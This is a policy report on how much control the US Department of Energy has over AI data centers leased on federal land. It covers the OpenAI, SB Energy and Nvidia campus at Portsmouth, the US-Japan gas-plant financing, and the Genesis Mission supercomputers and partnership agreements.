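The clauses that the Department of Energy may make mandatory would require a tenant to control invasive plants and prepare for wildfires. Neither these clauses nor the general requirements would oblige anyone to get a model evaluated, protect model weights to a set standard or report a training run. They also don't give the government priority over other customers when computing power is short.

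DOE would have learned something about the AI work from the bids, because bidders had to describe how efficiently the data center would train or run models, what hardware it would use and how often they would replace it. But DOE did not require the tenant to update this description when the chips or the training changed.

The drafts also do little to bind the AI developer. The clause against kickbacks requires the lessee to include the same rule in all its subcontracts, but the security plan and the foreign-influence clause have no such requirement. A duty to test models would need wording like that in the kickback clause to bind the developer.

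The request set some reporting duties, mainly about foreign ties, and left the rest to the final lease. DOE could therefore have required notice of training runs above a certain size without contradicting its Oak Ridge terms. It could still seek the same requirement at Paducah and Portsmouth if it has not yet signed those leases, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

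## Who controls what at the Portsmouth campus in Ohio?

The Department of Energy (DOE) controls very little of the Portsmouth campus. It has leased about 189 acres there to a company linked to SB Energy, and it has announced no contract with OpenAI. Private companies will own the data halls, the chips and the models. The government may have the most influence over the power supply, because it may end up controlling most of the gas-fired generation through a partnership with Japan.

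### The land

The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) names the tenant as Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, presumably the SB Energy affiliate that DOE had mentioned in March. The company may use the 189 acres for AI and cloud data centers and supporting equipment. That description does not limit which AI models the tenant's customers can train.

In the first phase of the lease, the company studies the ground and works out whether it can get permits and build. It must also largely complete an environmental site assessment. DOE exempted this work from detailed environmental study, but the exemption does not cover construction, so DOE would normally need to make another environmental decision before building starts on the federal land.

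The official wrote on April 29 that the company "has leased" the land, but in late August a DOE spokesman still spoke of completing and signing a lease at Portsmouth. Most likely, the April lease covers only what DOE calls "Batch 1", and the two sides were still negotiating over more land. If so, DOE can ask for new terms with each batch. The first batch is about a twentieth of the site, which Power Magazine (2026) puts at 3,700 acres, so DOE has plenty of land left to offer.

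DOE has not published the lease, so the rent, the length and the grounds for termination are unknown. It has not announced any lease term that concerns AI. DOE has announced that SB Energy will pay for faster cleanup, but not how much it will pay. *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) describes the company only as helping to fund the work. Faster cleanup also benefits SB Energy, because DOE must make contaminated land safe before handing it over for building.

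Most of the campus may stand on private land. SB Energy first described 2,700 private acres, but the federal permit record now covers 1,300. In November, Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that the company had halved the project area in its permit application. The federal record already listed 1,300 acres in August, so this may be the same reduction or a further one. If the private land totals 1,300 acres, the federal land leased so far would make up about an eighth of the campus. Losing private acreage should make SB Energy more eager to lease additional land from DOE, which would help DOE in the negotiations.

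It is also unclear which land will hold the first 800 megawatts. DOE's cleanup office expected development to begin on the 189 federal acres, but the two buildings under federal permit review are on private land. If OpenAI's first halls are on private land, DOE will have no landlord's rights over them.

### The data halls

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. The company was founded in 2019 and had about 250 employees when it applied for federal permitting help. It had completed or was building 5.8 gigawatts of power projects, so Portsmouth is larger than all of those projects combined.

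Nvidia, which makes the chips, told investors in its August quarterly report that the first 4.25 gigawatts would be spread over nine data centers, or about 470 megawatts each. At that size, OpenAI's full 8 gigawatts would need seventeen buildings, which is also the maximum in the terms Pike County published. In October, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reported a six-building plan found in filings with Ohio's environmental agency. Six buildings of the same average size would come to about 2.8 gigawatts.

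SB Energy will run the data center building, including its electrical and cooling systems. OpenAI will run the computers inside, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. SB Energy should therefore know how much electricity each hall uses, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation to find out what the chips are computing.

OpenAI also agreed in March to invest $500 million in SB Energy, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. Nvidia is adding $1.5 billion. If DOE asked SB Energy to enforce a condition that OpenAI opposed, SB Energy would have to confront a shareholder that is also the customer for the whole campus.

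### Who will own the gas plants?

Japan's $33.3 billion covers 9.2 of the roughly 10 gigawatts of new generation that the campus needs, and SB Energy will arrange the rest.

Outlets besides Baxtel also report that the US government will own the gas plants. Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* describes the government as "ultimately taking ownership". Switchgear Magazine (2026), citing Cleveland.com, reported that Japan would invest while the United States built and owned the infrastructure. The official documents do not confirm this, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), which it issued alongside the Commerce Department, does not name an owner.

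The investment agreement with Japan makes the reports plausible. The governments of Japan and the United States, in their *Memorandum of Understanding* of September 2025, set out how Japan would invest $550 billion in American projects:

1. A committee led by the Commerce Secretary recommends a project, and the president selects it.
2. Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the president may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.
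3. The United States creates a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the investment.
4. The United States or someone it appoints manages that company as its general partner, the partner that makes the decisions.
5. The project pays its spare cash to the company, which divides it between the two governments.

If the Ohio plants follow this model, the US government would control the company that holds the investment, although Japan had paid for it. The memorandum does not specify whether that company would own the plants or only a stake in the plants' owner. Japan and the United States will jointly own other gas projects under the agreement, according to E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects*. "Government-owned" may therefore mean a partnership that the US government runs and whose income it shares with Japan.

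The income would be substantial, and the two governments would probably share it equally for many years. Suppose Japan has paid in the full $33.3 billion, the plants last twenty years and the interest rate is 5 percent. Japan would then be entitled to about $3.3 billion in the first year, half of it interest and half repayment. The governments divide the cash equally until each has received that amount, and then 90 percent of any further cash goes to the United States. The plants would have to pay out about $6.7 billion that year before the split changed. If they ran four-fifths of the time and sold power at $60 a megawatt-hour, they would take in less than $4 billion, before fuel costs.

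This arrangement gives the government a reason to keep the campus running, because OpenAI's electricity use would pay for the plants. The Commerce Department could therefore lose money if DOE ended the ground lease. The memorandum also commits the government, where feasible, to arranging federal land and buyers for these projects' output.

Controlling the new power plants would not let the government easily shut down the whole campus. The first 800 megawatts of computing will rely mainly on existing lines. Shutting down the plants would leave later phases short of power, since the grid could hardly replace 9 gigawatts, but it could also hurt other customers because the plants will feed the regional grid rather than only the campus. The government's company would also have to honor its supply contracts or pay for breaking them.

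The plan could still change. The memorandum is not legally binding, either country can withdraw from it, and its investment period ends on January 19, 2029, the day before Trump's term does. SB Energy's permit plans so far cover only about 2 gigawatts of gas, on 770 acres south of the DOE site. Ohio's Power Siting Board must approve the plant. New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio* reports that, according to an official, the board agreed that state authority applies. States generally cannot regulate a federal facility without Congress's consent, so the board seems to be treating the plant as a private project, at least for now.

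### The chips and Nvidia's guarantee

Portsmouth will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity will hold about 1.5 million of its processors, worth $150 billion to $200 billion to the company. It also estimates that OpenAI could replace the processors several times over twenty years. The companies have not announced who will buy the chips. OpenAI could buy them itself or rent them from a finance company. If it rents them, the finance company would also have rights at the site.

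Nvidia agreed to support the financing in return for being the exclusive supplier. Lenders worry that OpenAI, which does not yet have a strong credit rating, could stop paying for buildings designed around its needs, so Nvidia guaranteed part of what SB Energy would lose if that happened. The guarantee covers defined parts of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion, rather than the whole cost of the campus.

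The guarantee generally takes effect for each building when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first building to be complete in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. The amount at risk grows as SB Energy completes more buildings and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia is released if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, or when the leases end.

According to the quarterly report, Nvidia has to pay only after "certain tenant defaults." Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, citing an earlier Nvidia filing, lists these as a failure by OpenAI to make required lease payments or an insolvency that leads to a lease default. SB Energy must then try to rent the buildings to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, to sell them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing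 the buildings*. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall.

Suppose the guaranteed value of one building is $11 billion and OpenAI stops paying. If a replacement tenant's lease is worth $8 billion, Nvidia owes $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but it probably couldn't if it went bankrupt.

Nvidia can also choose what happens after a default. It can take over the lease, require SB Energy to find a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait up to a year while covering the project's costs. These are stronger rights over who uses the campus than any DOE has announced for itself. Nvidia got them by taking on a risk of up to $105 billion, whereas DOE contributed a fairly small amount of land.

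### OpenAI's lease

OpenAI's lease almost certainly runs for twenty years. The companies' own documents all give that length, including OpenAI's announcement, SB Energy's press release (SB Energy, 2026), and the quarterly report Nvidia had to file with the federal securities regulator. So does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, published by SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* instead gives ten years.

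Nvidia refers to separate twenty-year leases for different parts of the campus. If the first begins in 2028 and the last in 2032, OpenAI could be using some of the buildings until 2052. But The Next Web reports that Nvidia's guarantee expires if OpenAI ends a lease "on its own terms", which suggests that OpenAI has some right to leave early. The companies have not published the conditions.

OpenAI has taken all of the roughly 8 gigawatts of computing the campus is designed to provide, and it starts paying only when completed capacity is available. DOE said in March that the data center "could" have capacity dedicated to research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. Unless the campus grows, that capacity would have to come out of OpenAI's share.

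### Permits and construction

Federal officials held a groundbreaking ceremony on March 20, 2026, before the tenant had finished assessing the federal land. By early December, no public record showed a data hall under construction. SB Energy has spent much of the year applying for permits.

The federal review is part of the FAST-41 permitting program. SB Energy asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for its private land but said it wanted no permitting support from DOE. The project qualified because it needed a NEPA review, would cost more than $200 million and was not eligible for a shorter process. In June it became the first project in the program's high-performance computing category, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026).

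The council's phrase "frontier training AI data center" appears to have no legal effect. SB Energy qualified on grounds that don't depend on what the computers do, so OpenAI could use the entire campus to answer customers' questions without affecting the listing. Besides the Corps' review of work in rivers and wetlands, the Fish and Wildlife Service is looking at bats that may live on the site.

The project has fallen behind schedule despite the listing. Data Center Frontier reported in August that the main reviews were due in late December 2026. On September 28 the council's director gave the Corps more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision, which the Permitting Dashboard now shows as due on January 29, 2027. Two of the four reviews are complete. SB Energy could start work on dry parts of the property before the Corps decides.

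Parts of the project also need Ohio's approval. In July the state's environmental agency found SB Energy's application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternative plans. The gas plant needs state approval too. Its developer hopes to start construction in early 2027 and begin producing power in the third quarter of 2028. AEP needs the siting board's approval for a roughly 50-mile high-voltage line to serve the later phases.

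Local opposition has been weaker than at many other data center sites. More than 100 residents attended an open house about the gas plant in July, and Inside Climate News saw no sign of an organized campaign. One opponent, Gina Doyle, attributed this to the area's loyalty to the old uranium plant, where almost everyone had worked or knew someone who had. The federal government was still promoting the project in October, when Tim Walsh, who runs DOE's cleanup program, visited Cincinnati (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

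### What DOE can do about OpenAI

OpenAI says it is working with DOE on the project, but neither has announced a contract between them. DOE therefore has no known landlord's right that it can enforce directly against OpenAI. It can act through SB Energy's affiliate on the leased federal land, as far as the unpublished lease allows. The middle column of the table assumes that the Portsmouth lease resembles the Oak Ridge drafts, which it may not.

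| Power | Directly against OpenAI | Through SB Energy, on federal land | Beyond DOE's reach under the known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | None known | Enter the site; learn who finances and supplies it | The content and size of training runs; test results for models |
| Secure | None known | Require guards, network protections and limits on foreign involvement | A set standard of protection for OpenAI's model weights |
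| Use | None known, though DOE can buy services like any customer | Seek computing power as part of the payment for more land | Priority over OpenAI's own work |
| Stop | None known | End the ground lease on the grounds it allows | Pausing one training run while the campus stays open |

None of these rights covers the halls on private land. If OpenAI linked buildings on both sides of the boundary into one cluster, DOE could inspect or close only the part on federal land.

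DOE may already have missed its best opportunity to ask for model testing. If the Portsmouth lease has the Oak Ridge clause on subletting, DOE would have had to approve OpenAI's August lease for any part of the 189 acres it covered, and could have asked for testing in return. DOE has not said whether its approval was required or whether it set any conditions.

SB Energy has made one promise that would directly affect the computers. According to the Department of Energy, the project will temporarily cut its electricity use or supply backup power to the local grid during grid emergencies and severe weather. OpenAI might have to slow or pause some of its work during such an emergency. But the promise is meant to keep power available to other customers, and it would not cover concerns about a dangerous model.

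DOE may also supply the campus with water, because OpenAI wants to use the department's existing water system. That would give DOE little leverage, since the cooling system recirculates its water and OpenAI expects the site to need only about as much as an office building once the cooling system is full.

### If OpenAI or the lessee defaulted

If OpenAI stopped paying after the first buildings opened, the campus would probably continue under another user. SB Energy would look for a new tenant, and Nvidia could take over the lease. Nvidia says it could offer the capacity to cloud companies, other businesses or other AI developers. DOE might be able to reject a replacement tenant on the federal land, but it would have no landlord's right to do so on the private land. A change of user there could undo any understanding DOE had reached with OpenAI.

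A default before the buildings were finished would be harder to resolve because Nvidia's guarantee would not yet apply. SB Energy and its lenders could be left with half-built halls. The guarantee also would not cover the last 3.75 gigawatts unless Nvidia uses its option to extend it. Tony Montgomery, a Pike County commissioner, told Inside Climate News that the county had asked how it could avoid being left with buildings nobody could use.

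The companies' financial ties add to the risk. OpenAI and Nvidia both invest in SB Energy, and Nvidia's sales depend partly on OpenAI. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," said Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI collapsed, replacement tenants would be scarce, and Nvidia would be earning less when it had to pay. The gas plants would also lose their main customer. They could sell power to the grid, but the US and Japanese governments might receive much less than they expected.

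DOE would gain more control if the lessee, Pike County Portsmouth DC, defaulted on the ground lease. DOE might be able to end the lease and claim the buildings on the 189 acres, though the lenders would almost certainly try to prevent this by correcting the breach or bringing in a new operator. Because the lessee is a limited liability company, DOE might be unable to recover unpaid costs from SB Energy or SoftBank unless one of them had guaranteed the lease. DOE also has not explained which company is legally bound to pay the cleanup money.

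OpenAI would not want to lose its data halls because someone else breached the main lease. Large subtenants commonly protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the landowner promises to let them stay if the main lease ends. This would give DOE a direct contract with OpenAI. DOE could ask for model testing or protection of the weights in exchange, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to agree, at least for the buildings on federal land. Neither DOE nor OpenAI has announced such an agreement.

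## What is the Genesis Mission, and what does it give the government?

In December 2025, OpenAI and 23 other organizations signed memorandums of understanding with DOE under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI's agreement concerns scientific research, and neither OpenAI nor DOE has linked it to Portsmouth. The Mission gives government researchers computing power and commercial AI models, but it does not give the government a say over what companies train in their own data centers, including those on federal land.

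### The American Science and Security Platform

President Trump launched the Mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*. In it, he compared the Mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's (White House, 2025). Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the program, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, coordinates the other agencies. DOE wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025). There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it will be hard to tell whether the Mission reaches that goal.

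The order requires DOE to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a network with four main parts. DOE already had many of the pieces.

The first is computing power from the supercomputers at DOE's national laboratories and from secure cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet. Together, these systems must be able to train large models, run finished ones and simulate physical systems.

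The second part is data. The government has paid for decades of experiments, and the order describes the results as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. DOE has to digitize records, put them into standard formats and track where they came from, because a model learns little from inconsistent data. The platform can also include companies' private data and synthetic data, which DOE's computers generate by simulation.

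AI models and agents are the third part. DOE is to provide foundation models for particular sciences. These large models are trained on broad data from one field, and researchers then adapt them to many tasks. Agents are AI systems that carry out work in several steps, such as choosing a simulation, running it and deciding what to try next.

The fourth part consists of laboratories and production facilities where AI selects the experiments and robots perform them.

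Suppose chemists want a molecule that separates rare-earth metals more cheaply. A model trained on past experiments proposes thousands of candidates, and an agent simulates them on a supercomputer and discards most. A robotic laboratory then makes and tests the best twenty, and the results are added to the model's training data. Most of the time saved comes from repeating this loop faster, so a slow robot or a badly labeled dataset can delay the whole process no matter how many chips DOE has.

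### Deadlines

The order set deadlines over the Mission's first year. Most of the early tasks called for internal lists and plans, which DOE did not have to publish, so it is often unclear whether the department finished on time.

| Deadline | Task | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | DOE proposes at least 20 national challenges | Done at some point before the July summit; exact date unclear |
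| 30 days after DOE's list | The White House coordinates an expanded list | Kratsios announced national challenges on July 22, about five months late if this was the first expanded list |
| 90 days (February 22) | DOE identifies available computing, storage and networks | Unclear, though DOE had announced new computers at Oak Ridge and Argonne before the order |
| 120 days (March 24) | DOE chooses its first data and models and plans how to add more | Unclear |
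| 240 days (July 22) | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| 270 days (August 21) | DOE seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Unclear; the first new computer opened to users in the fall |
| One year (November 24) | DOE reports to the president on progress and results | Unclear; the order does not require publication |

In July, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described Lux as likely to be the first part of the platform to become fully operational. Lux was still under construction, and DOE expected its funded projects to start using Lux in October. DOE could have met the August deadline with an older supercomputer, since the order did not require a new one. The order also directed DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only as far as Congress provided the money.

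### Money, challenges and results

DOE committed $320 million to the Mission's AI goals in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. In July 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Several agencies are contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Five billion dollars is about 1 percent of the highest estimate for the Portsmouth campus.

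The national challenges range from medicine to weapons. Researchers looking for the causes of chronic disease will be able to combine data from the health department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation. DOE plans to build detailed simulations of the power grid, called "digital twins", that engineers can experiment on safely. According to Burt, other challenges include detecting biological threats early, tracing them to their source and designing weapons systems faster.

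DOE announced the first 278 projects in July. In October it added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, along with six smaller ones. That brought the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Under the new awards, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate its fusion demonstration device to improve how it operates. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for designing crops and microbes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on software that runs particle accelerators with little human help.

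DOE now calls the technology in these projects "Super Intelligence," or SI, which seems to be mostly a new label for AI. DOE called Lux an "AI cluster" in 2025, and its Oak Ridge laboratory now calls the same machine an "SI cluster."

The Mission has produced more awards than results so far. DOE described only future work for the Phase II teams, which is reasonable for research funded within the past few months, though Gil said in October that the teams had already shown what was possible. The department also launched a graduate fellowship that month, with placements at national laboratories and companies (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026). The order had called for such programs but set no date.

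### Rules for outside partners

The order tells DOE to write four sets of rules for companies, universities and other partners, without giving a deadline for any of them.

The first is a set of standard agreements, including ones for using data and sharing models. The order suggests basing them on two existing kinds of contract. In a cooperative research and development agreement, a laboratory and a company work on a project together. Under federal law, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the company, and the government normally gets a free license to any invention the company's employees make in the project. A user facility agreement lets outsiders use a laboratory's equipment. DOE usually charges them nothing if they publish their results and the full cost if they keep the results private.

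A free license to inventions would not give the government a company's existing AI model. If OpenAI brought a model to a joint project on battery chemistry, DOE might receive rights to a new battery material, but OpenAI would still own the model and its weights unless the agreement provided otherwise.

The second set of rules covers who owns, licenses and sells what the Mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI system directed. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, so a company might be unable to patent a material that an AI system found largely on its own. Partners will want to know in advance how much a scientist has to contribute for a discovery to be patentable.

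Third, DOE must hold every outside partner to uniform, strict cybersecurity and data-access standards that enforce existing rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Fourth, DOE must vet the people and organizations that want to use the platform. The order does not require anyone to test a company's AI model for dangerous capabilities before DOE's scientists use it.

That omission matters most in biology, where one platform could combine pathogen data, models that design proteins and automated laboratories that make them. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, sees the order as a timely chance to modernize federal oversight of "dual-use" research, which could also help someone cause harm. DOE could do this through its partnership rules without new legislation, at least for work on its own platform.

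### The agreements with AI companies

DOE announced the 24 memorandums on December 18, 2025. The signers included five developers of frontier or near-frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and five chip companies (AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia). Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Oracle, which supply computers or cloud services, also signed. So did three young companies that apply AI to science and engineering (Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus and Radical AI). The other five signers were Accenture, Armada, DrivenData, Palantir and XPRIZE.

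A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do together, without obliging either to spend money or deliver anything. DOE described the signers as organizations "interested in collaborating". They had either answered a DOE request for information or already had related projects with the department, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Terms vary between companies. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" with DOE to adapt its memorandum to its automated laboratory.

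The one condition DOE announced on the companies' work is that anything they produce for the Mission must be "architecture-agnostic," meaning that software one company writes for the platform should also run on other companies' chips. The department did not mention access to model weights, reports on training runs or priority for government work.

Some signers were already working with DOE. OpenAI had been bringing its models into research at the national laboratories, and Amazon Web Services was developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory. These projects let DOE's scientists use commercial models much as a large business customer would.

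The later additions have mostly been research money, computing credits and technical help. In July 2026 Microsoft promised $40 million in credit for cloud computing and AI services over three years, plus $20 million for engineering and support. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the credit would keep about 760 chips running for all three years.

DOE also created a Genesis Mission Consortium in 2026 to bring in more partners. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. RTI International, a nonprofit research organization, runs it for DOE through a group called TechWerx. Members join working groups on subjects such as computing and robotics, according to DOE. DOE has not announced any agreement with consortium members or anyone else that lets it inspect a company's commercial training runs.

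### Lux and Discovery

DOE gets much more from its agreements with companies to build computers, which began a month before Trump signed the Genesis order. On October 27, 2025, it announced two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. Together, the projects involve more than $1 billion in public and private investment, but DOE is acquiring the machines in different ways, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025).

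Lux was the first machine under a new model in which DOE and companies share the investment and the computing power. A DOE official told reporters that the department would host the computers while the companies provided the machines and the capital spending (The Star, *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, 2025). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, says AMD is "co-investing with DOE", so the department is apparently contributing money as well as space. Neither DOE nor AMD has announced how they divided the cost or who owns the chips.

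They have not announced how they divide the computing time either. One private company, Arena Physica, said on November 12, 2026, that it planned to train its next model on Lux with AMD. The company, which builds models of electromagnetic fields, did not disclose how much time it would get, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The time may come from AMD's share, or DOE may have approved the work as research. If it comes from AMD's share, a company can use a machine in a government laboratory to develop a commercial product.

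The new model was supposed to cut the time needed to build a supercomputer from years to months. DOE planned to have Lux in early 2026, but the machine went live in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*), about thirteen months after the announcement. Discovery, the second machine, is expected to take much longer, arriving in 2028 and starting work in 2029.

DOE is buying Discovery from HPE through its traditional competitive process, so presumably the government will own the machine, or at least control all of its computing time, and companies will get access only on DOE's terms. The official spoke of companies providing both computers, but DOE's announcement applies the shared model only to Lux.

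Lux entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, at number 14 in November (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The ranking is of little use for comparing Lux with a frontier training cluster, because it uses a test of high-precision arithmetic and AI companies rarely enter their largest clusters. Cost is a better measure. At Paducah's cost per gigawatt, the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery would pay for less than 20 megawatts of data center. Oak Ridge already has buildings and power lines, so the money buys somewhat more there, but both machines are tiny compared with a campus like Portsmouth.

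### Equinox and Solstice

The machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago are larger. DOE announced them with Nvidia and Oracle a day after the Oak Ridge pair, in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Oracle would first give researchers access to Nvidia chips through its cloud. Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would follow in 2026, and then Solstice, with 100,000. DOE gave no opening date for Solstice.

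DOE said that government and industry would share both the investment and the computing power, as with Lux, but did not specify the shares or name an owner. Nvidia (2025) presented the chips as a US investment for public researchers. These statements leave open what Oracle and Nvidia receive for their part of the cost. If Oracle can sell its share of the computing time to cloud customers, public researchers will have only part of the machine.

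Solstice will draw about 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. That is a quarter of the power for the first phase at Portsmouth and a fortieth of the power for the whole campus. DOE expects scientists to train "new frontier models" for open science on the two Argonne machines. Scientists could train very capable models for chemistry or physics there, but Solstice would be too small to match the largest general-purpose training runs at a site like Portsmouth.

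| Computer | Who pays | Who owns it | Who gets the computing time | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | DOE and AMD; split not announced | Not announced | DOE and its partners; split not announced | Number 14 on the TOP500 | Live in November 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | DOE, through a normal purchase | Presumably the government | Users DOE approves | Far faster than Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |
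| Equinox, Argonne | DOE and companies; split not announced | Not announced | DOE and companies; split not announced | 10,000 chips, perhaps 20 megawatts | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | DOE and companies; split not announced | Not announced | DOE and companies; split not announced | 100,000 chips, about 200 megawatts | No date given |

Solstice is small by industry standards, but it could give DOE far more computing than the department could get as rent. If DOE received half of the machine, it would have 50,000 chips, compared with the roughly 22 that land rent at Oak Ridge might have bought.

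### Critics and DOE's replies

Some reports have accused Gil's office of taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. Gil denied this in an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The order provided no money, so agencies can pay for the Mission only with new funds from Congress or their existing budgets. The $5 billion "commitment" can include money that agencies would have spent on similar research anyway, such as a fusion simulation that might have won an ordinary DOE grant, so the figure does not settle the dispute. Checking Gil's denial would require comparing what each research program received before and after the Mission began.

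A second criticism is that the government is becoming dependent on a few suppliers. In *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, BISI, a British research institute, predicted that the Mission would tie the government and large technology companies closely together, because the companies would supply both the computing and the tools. The Lux and Argonne partnerships fit that prediction.

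DOE reduces its dependence on any one chip supplier by requiring products to work on different chips and by using AMD at Oak Ridge and Nvidia at Argonne. But it also plans to run models at Argonne with Nvidia's TensorRT software, which works only on Nvidia's chips. Scientists who build their work around TensorRT would have to adapt it before moving to Lux, an AMD machine at Oak Ridge. And if a supplier owns the chips in a shared machine, DOE could lose access to them when the partnership ends.

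BISI also said smaller institutions might get less access. The consortium does include 142 universities, and a call for proposals drew responses from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But membership does not guarantee computing time, and MIT, Harvard and two national laboratories are among the leaders of the Phase II projects.

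The platform's data also raises privacy and security problems. Combining health and environmental records could help explain a disease, but it could also reveal the identities of patients who couldn't be identified from either dataset alone. A central platform is also a more attractive target for spies than many separate archives. The order's vetting and cybersecurity rules are meant to address these risks. How well they protect the data will depend on the details DOE writes and on whether it enforces them against companies whose computers it needs.

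### The Mission and the four powers

The government has more control over its own laboratory computers than it has at Portsmouth. It owns the land and the building, and its contractor runs the site. Researchers normally have to describe their project before they get time on a DOE supercomputer, and the laboratory's staff can see how many chips each account is using, enforce security rules and cancel jobs. DOE therefore has all four powers to some degree over work on these machines, although its agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle may limit what it can do with the companies' share of the computing time.

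Outside the platform, the Mission mainly lets the government use commercial models, and only on terms the companies accept. The order does not require a company to report a training run, protect its weights or stop work in its own data center. An AI developer could leave the Mission and continue training as before.

DOE might gain a little influence through its data. Suppose a developer wanted unpublished results from fusion experiments to train a model in its own data center. DOE could require the developer to sign an agreement to secure the resulting model, share it with the laboratories or keep it from certain users. The agreement would cover only models trained on that data. Developers have built their best general models without special access to DOE's archives, so few would accept restrictions on those models to get it.

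No announced site lease is tied to the Genesis Mission. The Genesis order does not mention leasing land, and none of the companies that DOE chose to develop Portsmouth, Paducah or Savannah River signed the December memorandums. DOE did cite Trump's data center permitting order when it announced the Argonne computers, but those will be at a national laboratory, and DOE has not described a ground lease for them.

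DOE could still connect the two programs. The order requires DOE to identify computing available from industry partners, which could include part of a campus on leased land. For example, if SB Energy needs more land at Portsmouth, DOE could request computing capacity for research in exchange, on the platform's terms. OpenAI would have to agree to give up that capacity.

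## How much can the government ask for before developers build elsewhere?

The government can probably ask for a lot, provided its conditions do not delay the project or deter lenders. Developers want federal land mainly for speed and electricity. The land is worth very little compared with what they build on it, so cheap rent gives DOE almost no influence. A developer that can get power just as quickly on private land has little reason to accept the government's conditions.

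### What a developer gains

Uranium enrichment left behind much of the infrastructure a data center needs. At Paducah, the existing power lines, water system and fiber connections shorten the timetable considerably, according to Arnold (2026), writing for Kentucky's electric cooperatives. The old plant could draw up to 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River. The data center and its gas plant should need less than 5 million, according to a fact sheet from the project's developers, Paducah American Energy Hub (2026).

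The existing power lines matter most because, although they can't supply the whole campus, they let the first data halls open before the new power plants do. The developers hope to start running part of the data center in 2028, but the whole campus will take until 2031 or 2032, and the gas plant will not open before 2032. Existing lines will also supply the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth, but the later phases there need about $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to Data Center Frontier.

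Such connections are scarce. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data centers in a year. The firm expects energy shortages to keep US data center capacity in 2033 at least 63 gigawatts below what chip sales would imply.

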